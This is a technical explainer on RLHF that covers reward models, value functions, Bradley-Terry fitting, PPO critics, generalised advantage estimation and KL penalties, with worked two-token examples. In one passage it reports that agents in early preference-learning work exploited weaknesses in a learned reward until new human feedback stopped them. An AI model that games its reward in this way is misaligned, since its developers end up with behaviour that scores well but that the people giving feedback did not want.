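# Reward Models and Value Functions as Training Signals in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

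## Rewards, values and the usual training pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers and mark the one they prefer. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as the faithfulness of a summary or the helpfulness of a reply.

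The usual pipeline also includes a value function. A reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a value function predicts the score an unfinished answer will eventually receive. Everything both networks learn about human preferences comes from the same labels, and researchers disagree about whether training needs both.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning describes such step-by-step choices as a Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action that leads to a new state and perhaps a reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines these terms for text. The state $s_t$ is the prefix, which is the prompt $x$ plus whatever part of the answer already exists. The action $a_t$ is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the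 new state is the old prefix with that token appended. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the language model itself, which gives the probability of each next token.

Labellers judge whole answers, so every token gets a reward of zero except the last, which gets the score $r(x,y)$ of the complete answer $y$. Many reinforcement-learning problems shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but language-model work usually sets this factor to 1. The return, which is the total reward from some step onward, therefore equals the final score at every step. This makes credit assignment hard, because the single score for a 500-token answer doesn't show which of the 500 choices deserve credit for it.

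A coarser description treats the whole answer as a single action, so the episode ends after one step. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, presents both the token-level and response-level versions. In practice, RLHF mixes the two. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers fit the reward model as if an answer were one action, then apply the value function and policy updates token by token.

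Three definitions carry most of what follows. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give them in general form; with a single reward at the end they reduce to

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r(x,y) \mid s_t\,\right]$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r(x,y) \mid s_t, a_t\,\right]$$

$$A^{\pi} = Q^{\pi} - V^{\pi}$$

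The value $V$ of a prefix is the expected final reward if policy $\pi$ writes the rest. The Q-value of a token is the same expectation after appending that token to the prefix. The advantage $A$ is the token's Q-value minus the prefix's value, and it measures how much better or worse the token is than the policy's average choice there. Since appending a token is deterministic, the token's Q-value equals the value of the resulting prefix, or the reward itself if the token is the last. At any prefix, the advantages weighted by the policy's probabilities sum to zero.

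The superscript $\pi$ matters because the value of a prefix is defined only relative to the policy that will finish it, whereas the reward for a finished answer is the same whoever wrote it. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) makes this dependence explicit. For a model fitted offline, the continuations come from whatever produced the training data, but once the policy starts to train, they come from a different source.

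### A two-token example

Suppose the answers to a prompt are two tokens long. The first token is A or B, and the data policy (the model that wrote the answers in the training data) picks each with probability 0.5. After A, the second token is either C, which earns a reward of 1, or D, which earns 0. The data policy picks C with probability 0.3. After B, the reward is 0.6 whatever the second token is.

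The value after A is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$. The value after B is 0.6. The value at the prompt is the average of the two, 0.45. So A's advantage is −0.15 and B's is +0.15.

| Prefix | Next token | Probability under data policy | Value of prefix | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt | A | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| prompt | B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.6 | +0.15 |
| prompt, A | C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 |
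| prompt, A | D | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| prompt, B | any | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The advantages along any path add up to the final reward minus the value at the prompt. For A then C, adding the two advantages to the prompt's value gives $0.45 - 0.15 + 0.7 = 1$, which is the final reward.

The best answer in the example begins with A, the token with the negative advantage. A is the worse choice here because the policy usually follows it with D. If the policy always followed A with C, the value after A would be 1 and A would be the better choice, even though the reward of every finished answer would be the same.

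### How the pipeline came together

The method took shape on tasks that did not involve language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better one in each pair. A network fitted to those choices supplied the reward. While the agent acted, people kept comparing clips of its behaviour, and the network kept refitting to all the comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, which made the approach affordable.

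Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model. Labellers chose the best of four continuations, and the team trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They also penalised the policy for drifting away from the original model. For continuing text in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough to produce a model that people preferred to the untuned one 86% of the time. For summarisation, however, models trained with 60,000 comparisons learned mostly to copy whole sentences, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

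Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, next improved the data by sending large batches of comparisons to labellers between training rounds instead of collecting labels during training. They also gave the critic, the value network that PPO trains, its own parameters, because updates to a network shared with the policy could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. The critic started as a copy of the reward model. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger.

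*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, then applied the recipe to general instructions. It used a separate dataset for each stage of training. About 13,000 prompts came with demonstrations of good behaviour, for supervised training. About 33,000 came with rankings of four to nine model answers each, for the reward model. Another 31,000 or so had no human labels and served only as prompts for PPO. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

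By 2022, developers were already choosing reward models partly for how well they could initialize the value function. Ouyang and colleagues, who still started the value function from the reward model, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. A 175-billion-parameter model might have predicted held-out preferences better, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the value function. Using it would also have considerably increased the compute needed for PPO.

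### Four networks in one training step

During PPO the standard pipeline keeps at least four networks in memory, which *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists as follows:

- The policy (or actor) writes the answers. It starts as the supervised model, and every step updates it.
- The reference policy is a frozen copy of that same supervised model. It supplies the token probabilities against which the pipeline measures drift.
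- The reward model scores each finished answer. It is frozen too.
- The critic estimates the value of each prefix. It starts as a copy of the reward model but keeps training, with a squared-error loss on the returns that the current policy's answers receive.

*HetRL* (2025), a paper on distributing this work over mixed hardware, describes the fixed order of a single step. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts. The reference policy, the reward model and the critic each process those answers. The results are then used to update the policy and the critic once each.

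The policy update follows a gradient of the form

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat{A}_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of the advantage and $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The update makes tokens with a positive estimate more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. One could put the plain final reward in place of $\hat{A}_t$ and still be right on average, but Schulman and colleagues note that the advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible.

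The two-token example shows how a critic can reduce noise. Suppose the policy, still identical to the data policy, writes A then C and earns 1. Subtracting the value at the prompt from the final reward credits A with $1 - 0.45 = +0.55$, so this sample pushes the probability of A up. When the policy writes A then D, the credit is −0.45. Weighted 30 to 70, the two credits average to −0.15, the true advantage, but it takes many samples to get there. A critic that already has the right value after A gives $0.3 - 0.45 = -0.15$ on every sample, though a critic with the wrong value gives the wrong credit. Generalised advantage estimation (Schulman and colleagues), the usual choice in PPO, blends the two estimates. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 relies on the final reward and tolerates a bad critic, while lower settings reduce noise but depend more on the critic's accuracy.

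PPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy generated the answer, and removes the incentive to push the ratio of the two outside a set range, which was 0.8 to 1.2 for InstructGPT. This keeps each update small, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can drift over many updates.

For that there is the KL penalty, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The pipeline trains on an adjusted reward:

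$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ scales the penalty for departing from it. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the penalty splits into one term per token. A policy that raised the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.8 would incur a penalty of $\beta \log 1.6$, about $0.47\beta$, each time it wrote B. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, that is less than 0.01. Intermediate tokens therefore do carry a reward in PPO, and the critic's target includes the penalties on later tokens, but the part of the reward that comes from human judgement is still assigned only to the last token.

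Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps variety in the policy's answers, which might otherwise collapse into one kind, and it keeps those answers close to text like the reward model's training data, because the scores mean little on other text. Ziegler and colleagues add a third purpose for their style tasks, where labellers judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

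Running all four networks takes a lot of memory. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that a network in training needs about 18 bytes per parameter and a frozen one 2. With two of each, the total is about 40 bytes per parameter, or some 280 gigabytes if each network has 7 billion parameters. The critic accounts for nearly half of this, which is one reason for the popularity of methods that drop it, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the reinforcement-learning stage needs at least a policy and a reward model, with a frozen copy of the policy for the penalty. Nikulkov nonetheless describes PPO as the most common algorithm when the reward model is learned.

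### What fixed feedback means

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* on the fact that no new ground-truth rewards, meaning actual human judgements of answers, arrive while the policy trains in this pipeline. InstructGPT's PPO runs, for example, lasted 256,000 episodes. In each episode the policy produced a new answer and the reward model scored it, but all the human data behind those scores had been collected before the first episode began.

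Training therefore doesn't correct errors in the reward model. Suppose the comparisons included few answers beginning with B, and the reward model predicts 0.9 for them where people would have given 0.6. PPO can sample B ten thousand times and will get 0.9 each time. The critic will also learn 0.9, which is the correct estimate of its target, the reward model's score. More sampling reduces the noise in that estimate but doesn't fix the reward model's error. Only the KL penalty limits how far the policy shifts toward B, and it would do so just as much if 0.9 were right.

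Some tasks, by contrast, can be checked automatically. A program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against a set of tests, can score every answer the policy writes, including kinds that nobody foresaw, though the score is only as good as the check. An experiment by Ziegler and colleagues gives some idea of how much is lost when a learned reward model replaces such a program. They used a sentiment classifier in place of the human, treated its output as the true reward, and trained some policies directly on it and others on a reward model fitted to a limited number of its choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 queries to the classifier, the policies trained on the reward model did nearly as well as those trained directly. This is probably a favourable case, though, because a classifier labels much more consistently than a person.

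Other pipelines collect new labels during training. Christiano and colleagues did this and found that the new feedback stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ziegler and colleagues compared a policy trained this way, with the reward model retrained as the policy changed, to one trained only on labels for the original model's outputs. People preferred the first policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time, but on the style tasks the extra labels made practically no difference. Even InstructGPT's procedure allows for further rounds, with new comparisons on the latest policy and a new reward model, although most of its comparison data came from the supervised models. Feedback is therefore fixed only within a round of training, and a developer can always pay for more labels and start another round.

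Researchers hold four views on how reward models and value functions relate within such a round. In the conventional view, the reward model sets the goal and the value function is an aid that must be updated as the policy changes. Huang and colleagues argue that a value model fitted once to the same preference data and then frozen can replace the reward model. Nikulkov argues that one network can do both jobs. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, question what the labels measure. If people judge how good the decisions were, the "reward model" learns an advantage. The four views disagree about whether each approach produces the same policy from the same preference data, whether a frozen estimate stays accurate after the policy changes, and whether token-level values train a policy better than one score per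 answer.

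## How reward models and value functions are fitted

The four views start from the same two networks, a reward model and a value function, which have nearly identical architectures. Each is usually a pretrained language model with a small extra layer, called a head, that turns the model's internal state at a token into one number. The reward model uses only the number at the answer's last token, while the value function uses the number at every token. The meaning of these numbers depends on the data, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and the target that the output is trained to approximate.

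### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Each item of preference data holds a prompt $x$, the answer a labeller chose, $y_c$, and the answer the labeller rejected, $y_r$. Nobody observes a score, so fitting one requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives every answer a positive strength and sets the chance of choosing an answer equal to its share of the pair's total strength. Writing the strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, gives

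$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Training then looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is a product over pairs, so taking the logarithm turns it into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into a loss. For one pair, the loss is

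$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

For each comparison, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the two scores has magnitude $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, the probability the model gives to the answer the labeller rejected. If many people compare the same two answers, the gradients cancel when $\sigma(\text{gap})$ equals the fraction who chose the first. Scores are therefore measured in log-odds. Suppose the rewards in the two-token example (1 for A then C, 0 for A then D, 0.6 for anything starting with B) are Bradley-Terry scores. People would then prefer AC to B in $\sigma(0.4)$ of comparisons, about 60%, B to AD in 65%, and AC to AD in 73%. Given enough comparisons at these rates, minimising the loss recovers the gaps of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.

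In practice, developers make only one pass through the data because more passes tend to overfit, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The loss uses only the output at the last token, so training doesn't shape the outputs at earlier tokens, and a standard reward model's earlier outputs don't work as a value function. Nikulkov tested this on a standard reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B. The output at the last token was higher for the preferred answer 92.6% of the time, while the output halfway through was higher for it 51.1% of the time, barely above chance.

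### What comparisons leave open

Any number $c(x)$ added to the scores of all the answers to a prompt cancels when one score is subtracted from another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, states the general result that the shifted rewards give exactly the same preference probabilities. In the example, scores of 11, 10 and 10.6 fit the comparisons just as well as 1, 0 and 0.6.

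Adding a constant to every score does no harm as long as training only compares answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score also raises the value at the prompt from 0.45 to 10.45, so every advantage stays the same. The policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty doesn't change either. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, and the rescaling removes the constant. The constant matters when comparing scores across prompts, for example when discarding every answer that scores below 5. It also adds noise to the gradient if training doesn't subtract a baseline.

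The constant must be the same for all answers to a prompt, though. Adding 0.5 only to answers that begin with A would raise the predicted share for AC over B from 60% to 71%, which would not match the data.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when such ambiguity matters. It groups together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, since more of that data can't distinguish them. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function in the group leads to the same result. For example, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change which responses meet a single quality threshold set for all prompts.

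The same framework includes a less obvious change, potential shaping, which moves reward between the tokens of an answer. It adds $\Phi(\text{new prefix}) - \Phi(\text{old prefix})$ to the reward for each token, where $\Phi$ is any function of the prefix that is zero for finished answers. Without discounting, these additions cancel along the answer except for $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$, another per-prompt constant. If $\Phi$ is the value function, the reward for each token becomes its advantage, so A then C earns −0.15 and then +0.7, instead of 0 and then 1. Both versions fit comparisons of whole answers equally well, because these comparisons can determine the total reward of an answer, up to the constant, but not how that total is divided among its tokens.

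The total scores also depend on which answers labellers compared. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition for fitting scores to a fixed set of answers: the comparisons must link them all into one strongly connected network. If labellers had compared AC only with AD, no data would place B relative to either. A neural network would still output a score for B, but that score would come from B's resemblance to other answers in the data. The condition also fails if AC wins every comparison with AD. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so the data fix the order of the two answers but not the distance between them. That distance matters in training because doubling all the scores has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$.

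All of this assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways people violate this assumption. They may prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. When labellers' preferences differ, pairwise choices aren't enough to identify the mix of preferences, which requires rankings of three or more answers.

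*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a further problem that would remain even if everyone agreed. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal the reward gap times an attention multiplier, plus a default lean towards one of the answers. The 60% preference for AC over B corresponds to log-odds of 0.4. A reward gap of 0.4 with full attention would explain this, but so would no reward gap and a lean of 0.4 towards AC, perhaps because it appeared first on the screen. For any candidate reward, some set of leans reproduces the data exactly, so neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger network would identify the correct reward. The practical effect depends on how large the leans are, and a developer can reduce some of them, for instance by shuffling the order of the answers.

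### Three targets for a value function

Fitting a value function instead requires prefixes, each paired with the final score of an answer that continued it. The standard loss is the squared error $(V(s_t) - \text{target}_t)^2$ at every prefix, and three choices of target are common.

The Monte Carlo target is the final score itself, $r(x,y)$, copied to every prefix of the answer.

A prefix's value equals the average value of the prefixes one token longer, so the temporal-difference target replaces the final score with the current prediction for the next prefix, $V(s_{t+1})$. It uses the real score only at the last token. The reward therefore affects predictions near the end of the answer first, and earlier predictions improve as later ones do.

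The mixed target, the usual one in PPO, adds the generalised advantage estimate to the critic's old prediction. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, write it as

$$\text{target}_t = V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}$$

Without discounting, $\delta_t = V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}) - V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$ for every token but the last, where the final score $r$ replaces the next value. For a two-token answer, the sum at the prompt simplifies to $(1-\lambda)V_{\text{old}}(s_1) + \lambda r$, where $s_1$ is the prompt plus the first token. This is a weighted average of the temporal-difference and Monte Carlo targets.

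Suppose the critic in the example correctly predicts a value of 0.6 after B, but predicts 0.5 after A, where the true value is 0.3. The targets at the prompt are then as follows.

| Answer | Probability | Monte Carlo | Temporal difference | Mixed, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.15 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A, D | 0.35 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B, any | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

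Only the Monte Carlo target has the correct average, 0.45, but its individual values range from 0 to 1. The temporal-difference targets barely vary, but they are wrong by 0.1 on average until the critic's prediction after A improves. That prediction will improve because all three targets after A equal the final reward, which is 1 or 0 and averages 0.3. Once the critic has learned this average, the temporal-difference average at the prompt is also 0.45.

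In long answers, $\lambda$ has a larger effect than the table suggests. With 100 tokens still to write, the final score has a weight of $\lambda^{99}$ in the mixed target. At $\lambda = 0.95$ that is 0.6%, and the other 99.4% comes from the critic's later predictions. Nikulkov set $\lambda$ to 1 in the PPO runs, which makes the mixed target identical to the Monte Carlo target.

### Why the answer depends on who finishes the text

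Squared error has a simple minimiser. If answers that continue a given prefix have an average reward of $m$, then predicting $v$ for that prefix costs on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r - v)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}(r) + (m - v)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on $v$, so the best prediction is $v = m$, the mean final reward over the continuations in the data. Nikulkov proves this for the Monte Carlo target and, working backwards from the last token, for the temporal-difference target. The second proof assumes that training treats the next prediction as a constant. If training can also move the target towards the prediction, the loss is minimised when the prediction at each prefix is halfway between the previous prediction and the expected next one. The predictions then change smoothly from token to token, but they are not expected rewards.

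The mean is over the continuations in the dataset. The fitted value after A is 0.3 because the data policy follows A with C 30% of the time, and it would be 0.9 if the policy did so 90% of the time.

Preference datasets often mix answers from several models, and the fitted value may then not match the value for any of them. Suppose two models contribute equally many answers, and an answer that begins with A earns a reward of 1 if C comes next and 0 otherwise. The first model begins with A 90% of the time and follows it with C in 10% of those answers, while the second begins with A 10% of the time and always follows it with C. The value after A is 0.1 for the first model and 1 for the second. The fitted value is 0.19, because 90% of the answers that begin with A come from the first model.

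Kernbach and colleagues encountered this dependence in simulated robotics. They trained a policy to imitate an expert and wanted a critic ready before PPO began. They had the expert's recorded returns, but the policy only approximated the expert, so they ran the policy and fitted the critic to the returns it obtained. Compared with pretraining the policy alone, adding this critic cut the number of steps needed to reach a target score by about 31% on average, although it didn't help on three of the 15 tasks. The comparison didn't include a critic fitted to the expert's returns, so it doesn't establish that the extra runs were necessary.

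### Classification instead of squared error

Binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, has the same minimiser as squared error when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a prefix is then the probability that the final answer will be correct. Outcome reward models, which some developers use for mathematics, are trained this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes giving every token the label of the finished answer and training the model to predict that label from each prefix. By the definitions used here, such a model is a value function for whichever policy wrote the data, despite its name. The textbook still distinguishes the two because an outcome reward model has fixed labels, whereas a critic's targets usually come from the current policy and change with it.

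*Start Classifying* (2026) tests whether a classification loss trains a better critic for PPO. The method, HL-Gauss, divides the range of possible values into 101 bins, and the critic outputs a probability for each. The target is a narrow bell curve around the observed return, spread over neighbouring bins. PPO uses only the mean of the predicted distribution, so the policy update is unchanged. On five sets of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.7% correct after training with this critic and 15.9% with a squared-error critic. A version that put the whole target in one bin scored 14.9%, and one with just two outcomes scored 15.5%, so the gain didn't come from more outputs alone or from treating the task as classification alone.

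According to the paper, squared error has the right minimiser, and the difference comes from how well training reaches it. Its squared-error critic was overconfident on prefixes that were likely to fail. In the two-token example, a critic that predicts 0.5 after A instead of 0.3 credits C with +0.5 rather than +0.7 and D with −0.5 rather than −0.3. With $\lambda$ at 1, as in these experiments, such an error in the baseline only adds noise and does not change the average gradient, at least before PPO's clipping. Lower noise is therefore probably a large part of the benefit. All the tasks had automatically checkable answers, with rewards of 0 or 1. Scores from a preference-trained reward model have no fixed range and include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so choosing the bins would be harder and the gain may not carry over to them.

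### Future KL charges

A value function fitted only to preference scores leaves out the KL penalties on later tokens, which a standard PPO critic's target includes.

Suppose training has raised the probability of C after A from 0.3 to 0.8. The expected score after A is now 0.8. The KL divergence at that step is $0.8 \log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 \log(0.2/0.7)$, about 0.53, so at InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 the critic's target is 0.79. The difference is small for one token but grows over a long answer. An average divergence of 0.05 per token over 500 remaining tokens would total 25, and the KL penalty would lower the target by 0.5. Nikulkov, who wanted a single network to serve as reward model and value function, avoided this difference by putting the KL penalty in the policy's loss instead of in the reward.

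Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, take the opposite course and fit a value that includes the charges. They use the soft-optimal value, meaning the value of a prefix under the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty. Because appending a token is deterministic, this value has a closed form:

$$V^{*}(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid s\right]$$

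The expectation is over continuations by the reference policy, so computing it does not require the optimal policy. In the two-token example, with the data policy as reference, the soft-optimal value after B is always 0.6. After A it is 0.42 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.76 when $\beta$ is 0.2. A is the better start at the lower $\beta$ because the penalty for departing from the reference is small enough that the policy can move most of its probability to C.

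The formula depends on the whole distribution of rewards after a prefix, because two prefixes with the same mean reward can have different soft-optimal values. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit a histogram of the final reward, or a single probability when the reward is 0 or 1. To collect data, they have the current policy start an answer and the reference policy finish it, so the network trains on prefixes that the current policy reaches, while its target stays fixed as the policy improves.

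### Labels of +1 and −1

Fitting a value function without a reward model requires numerical targets, but preference data contain only choices. Huang and colleagues, who propose training policies with a frozen value model, tried two ways of getting these targets. One used scores from an existing reward model. The other assigned +1 to the chosen answer and −1 to the rejected answer and treated these values as returns.

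By the argument about squared error, the second method fits the mean label. For a finished answer, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{label} \mid y] = P(y \text{ wins}) - P(y \text{ loses}) = 2\,P(y \text{ wins}) - 1$$

which is a rescaled win rate against the answers that $y$ happened to meet. A Bradley-Terry fit corrects for the strength of those opponents, and this one doesn't.

Regression on the labels can rank two responses in the opposite order from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same comparisons. Suppose labellers in the two-token example compared B with AD nine times as often as with AC, and never compared AC with AD. B then wins 62% of its comparisons, mostly against the weaker AD, and its mean label is +0.24. AC wins 60% of its comparisons, all against B, and its mean label is +0.20. The regression ranks B first, although people prefer AC in direct comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model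 gives AC a reward 0.4 higher than B's.

The bias disappears if every answer faces the same mix of opponents, because a higher Bradley-Terry score then always means a higher win rate. The numbers still differ from Bradley-Terry scores because they must stay between −1 and +1, which compresses large gaps. The labels remove the per-prompt constant because each pair contributes one +1 and one −1, so the value at every prompt is 0.

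Huang and colleagues found that the value model fitted to +1 and −1 labels gave the preferred answer the higher value in about 67% of held-out pairs, compared with 64% for the one fitted to reward-model scores. This suggests that opponent bias did little damage on their data, but held-out pairs from the same dataset share its pattern of opponents, so the test would probably miss much of the bias. Bradley-Terry scores can also have this bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a single score fitted to the pooled choices of many people reflects how the developers sampled the comparisons and which loss they used. The opponents wouldn't matter if the Bradley-Terry model were correct and there were plenty of data, but a single Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the choices of people who disagree with one another.

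### Targets for unfinished answers

Labellers judge whole answers, but a value function needs a target at every prefix. Copying the final label to every prefix gives a good opening a low target whenever the answer later goes wrong. This averages out if the dataset contains many continuations of the same opening, as it does for A in the example. In real data, almost every prefix longer than a few words occurs only once, so the network has to average over similar prefixes, and the quality of its estimate depends on how well it identifies them.

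Applying the Bradley-Terry loss to prefixes doesn't solve this, because it fits the log-odds that a prefix will lead to a win rather than the expected score. If the scores in the example are ten times larger (10, 0 and 6), answers that begin with A beat B about 30% of the time, nearly always by way of C. The log-odds are then about −0.9, while the gap between the expected scores is $3 - 6 = -3$.

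A developer can get better targets by sampling many continuations from a prefix and averaging their scores. With a learned reward model, this takes computing time but no new labels, and it makes explicit which policy's value is being estimated. People can also judge each step, and process reward models for mathematics rely on such labels. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that these labels mark whether a step is correct, not whether the answer is likely to succeed. A correct step in an approach that is unlikely to reach the right answer would get a good label but have a low value.

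The table compares a standard reward model with a value function fitted to its scores.

| | Reward model | Value function |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Pairs of finished answers to one prompt, with a choice | Prefixes, each with the final score of an answer that continued it |
| Output that counts | Last token | Every token |
| Usual loss | $-\log \sigma(\text{score gap})$ | Squared error, or cross-entropy over bins |
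| Target | None for a single answer, only a choice between two | Final score, next prefix's value, or a blend |
| Fitted quantity | Score of an answer, in log-odds | Mean final score over continuations, minus future KL charges in standard PPO |
| Effect of a new policy | Same meaning, but less familiar answers to score | Different correct value for the same prefix |
| Left open by comparisons | A constant per prompt, and the division of reward among tokens | The reward model's constant per prompt |
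| Two-token example | AC 1, AD 0, B 0.6, plus any constant | Prompt 0.45, after A 0.3, after B 0.6, under the data policy |

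## First view: the reward model sets the goal and the value function follows the policy

In the conventional view, the reward model and the value function have different roles because training maximises the average KL-penalised reward of the policy's answers, which is defined using the reward model but not the value function.

Two developers with the same reward model, reference policy and $\beta$ have the same training objective, even if their critics assign different values to every prefix. Nobody can compute the gradient of this objective exactly, so training has to estimate it from sampled answers. The critic matters only because a good one makes that estimate less noisy.

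The reward model can stay frozen because an answer's score doesn't depend on which policy wrote it, but the critic must be refitted throughout training because the correct value of a prefix depends on the policy that completes it. Once training has raised the probability of C after A from 0.3 to 0.9, for example, a critic that still outputs 0.3 there is wrong. Refitting requires no new human labels because the reward model scores the policy's new answers.

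### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum over answers of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is an average over sampled answers:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Now subtract from the reward, at each token, a number $b(s_t)$ that depends only on the prefix. On average this changes the gradient at that token by $-b(s_t)$ times

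$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of the possible next tokens always sum to 1, so the contribution of $b$ to the gradient averages to zero. The KL penalty makes the reward depend on $\theta$, but differentiating the penalty itself adds only $-\beta$ times the average of $\nabla \log \pi$, which is zero for the same reason.

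Schulman and colleagues prove a more general version, in which $b$ may depend on anything sampled before the token $a_t$ but not on $a_t$ or what follows it.

Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ controls the choice between A and B in the example, with $\pi(\text{A}) = \sigma(\theta) = 0.5$. Then $\nabla \log \pi$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and each sampled answer changes $\theta$ by its gradient times $(r - b)$.

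| Answer | Probability | $b = 0$ | $b = 0.45$ | $b = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.15 | +0.5 | +0.275 | −4.5 |
| A, D | 0.35 | 0 | −0.225 | −5 |
| B, any | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.075 | +4.7 |
| Average push | | −0.075 | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Variance | | 0.077 | 0.026 | 22.8 |

All three baselines give the same average update, which lowers the probability of A. Using the true value at the prompt, 0.45, as the baseline cuts the variance by about two thirds compared with no baseline. A baseline of 10 makes the variance nearly 900 times larger than a baseline of 0.45 does, so training would need far more samples, but the average update would still be in the right direction.

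### What lambda controls

Generalised advantage estimation lets the critic do more than supply a baseline. Besides comparing the final reward with the prediction at the current prefix, one can stop $k$ tokens later and use the critic's prediction there in place of the reward:

$$\hat{A}^{(k)}_t = V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

with the final reward replacing $V(s_{t+k})$ once the answer has ended. Schulman and colleagues average these estimates with weights proportional to $\lambda^{k-1}$. The average simplifies to $\sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}$, the same sum as in the critic's mixed target, where $\delta_t$ is the change in the prediction from one prefix to the next.

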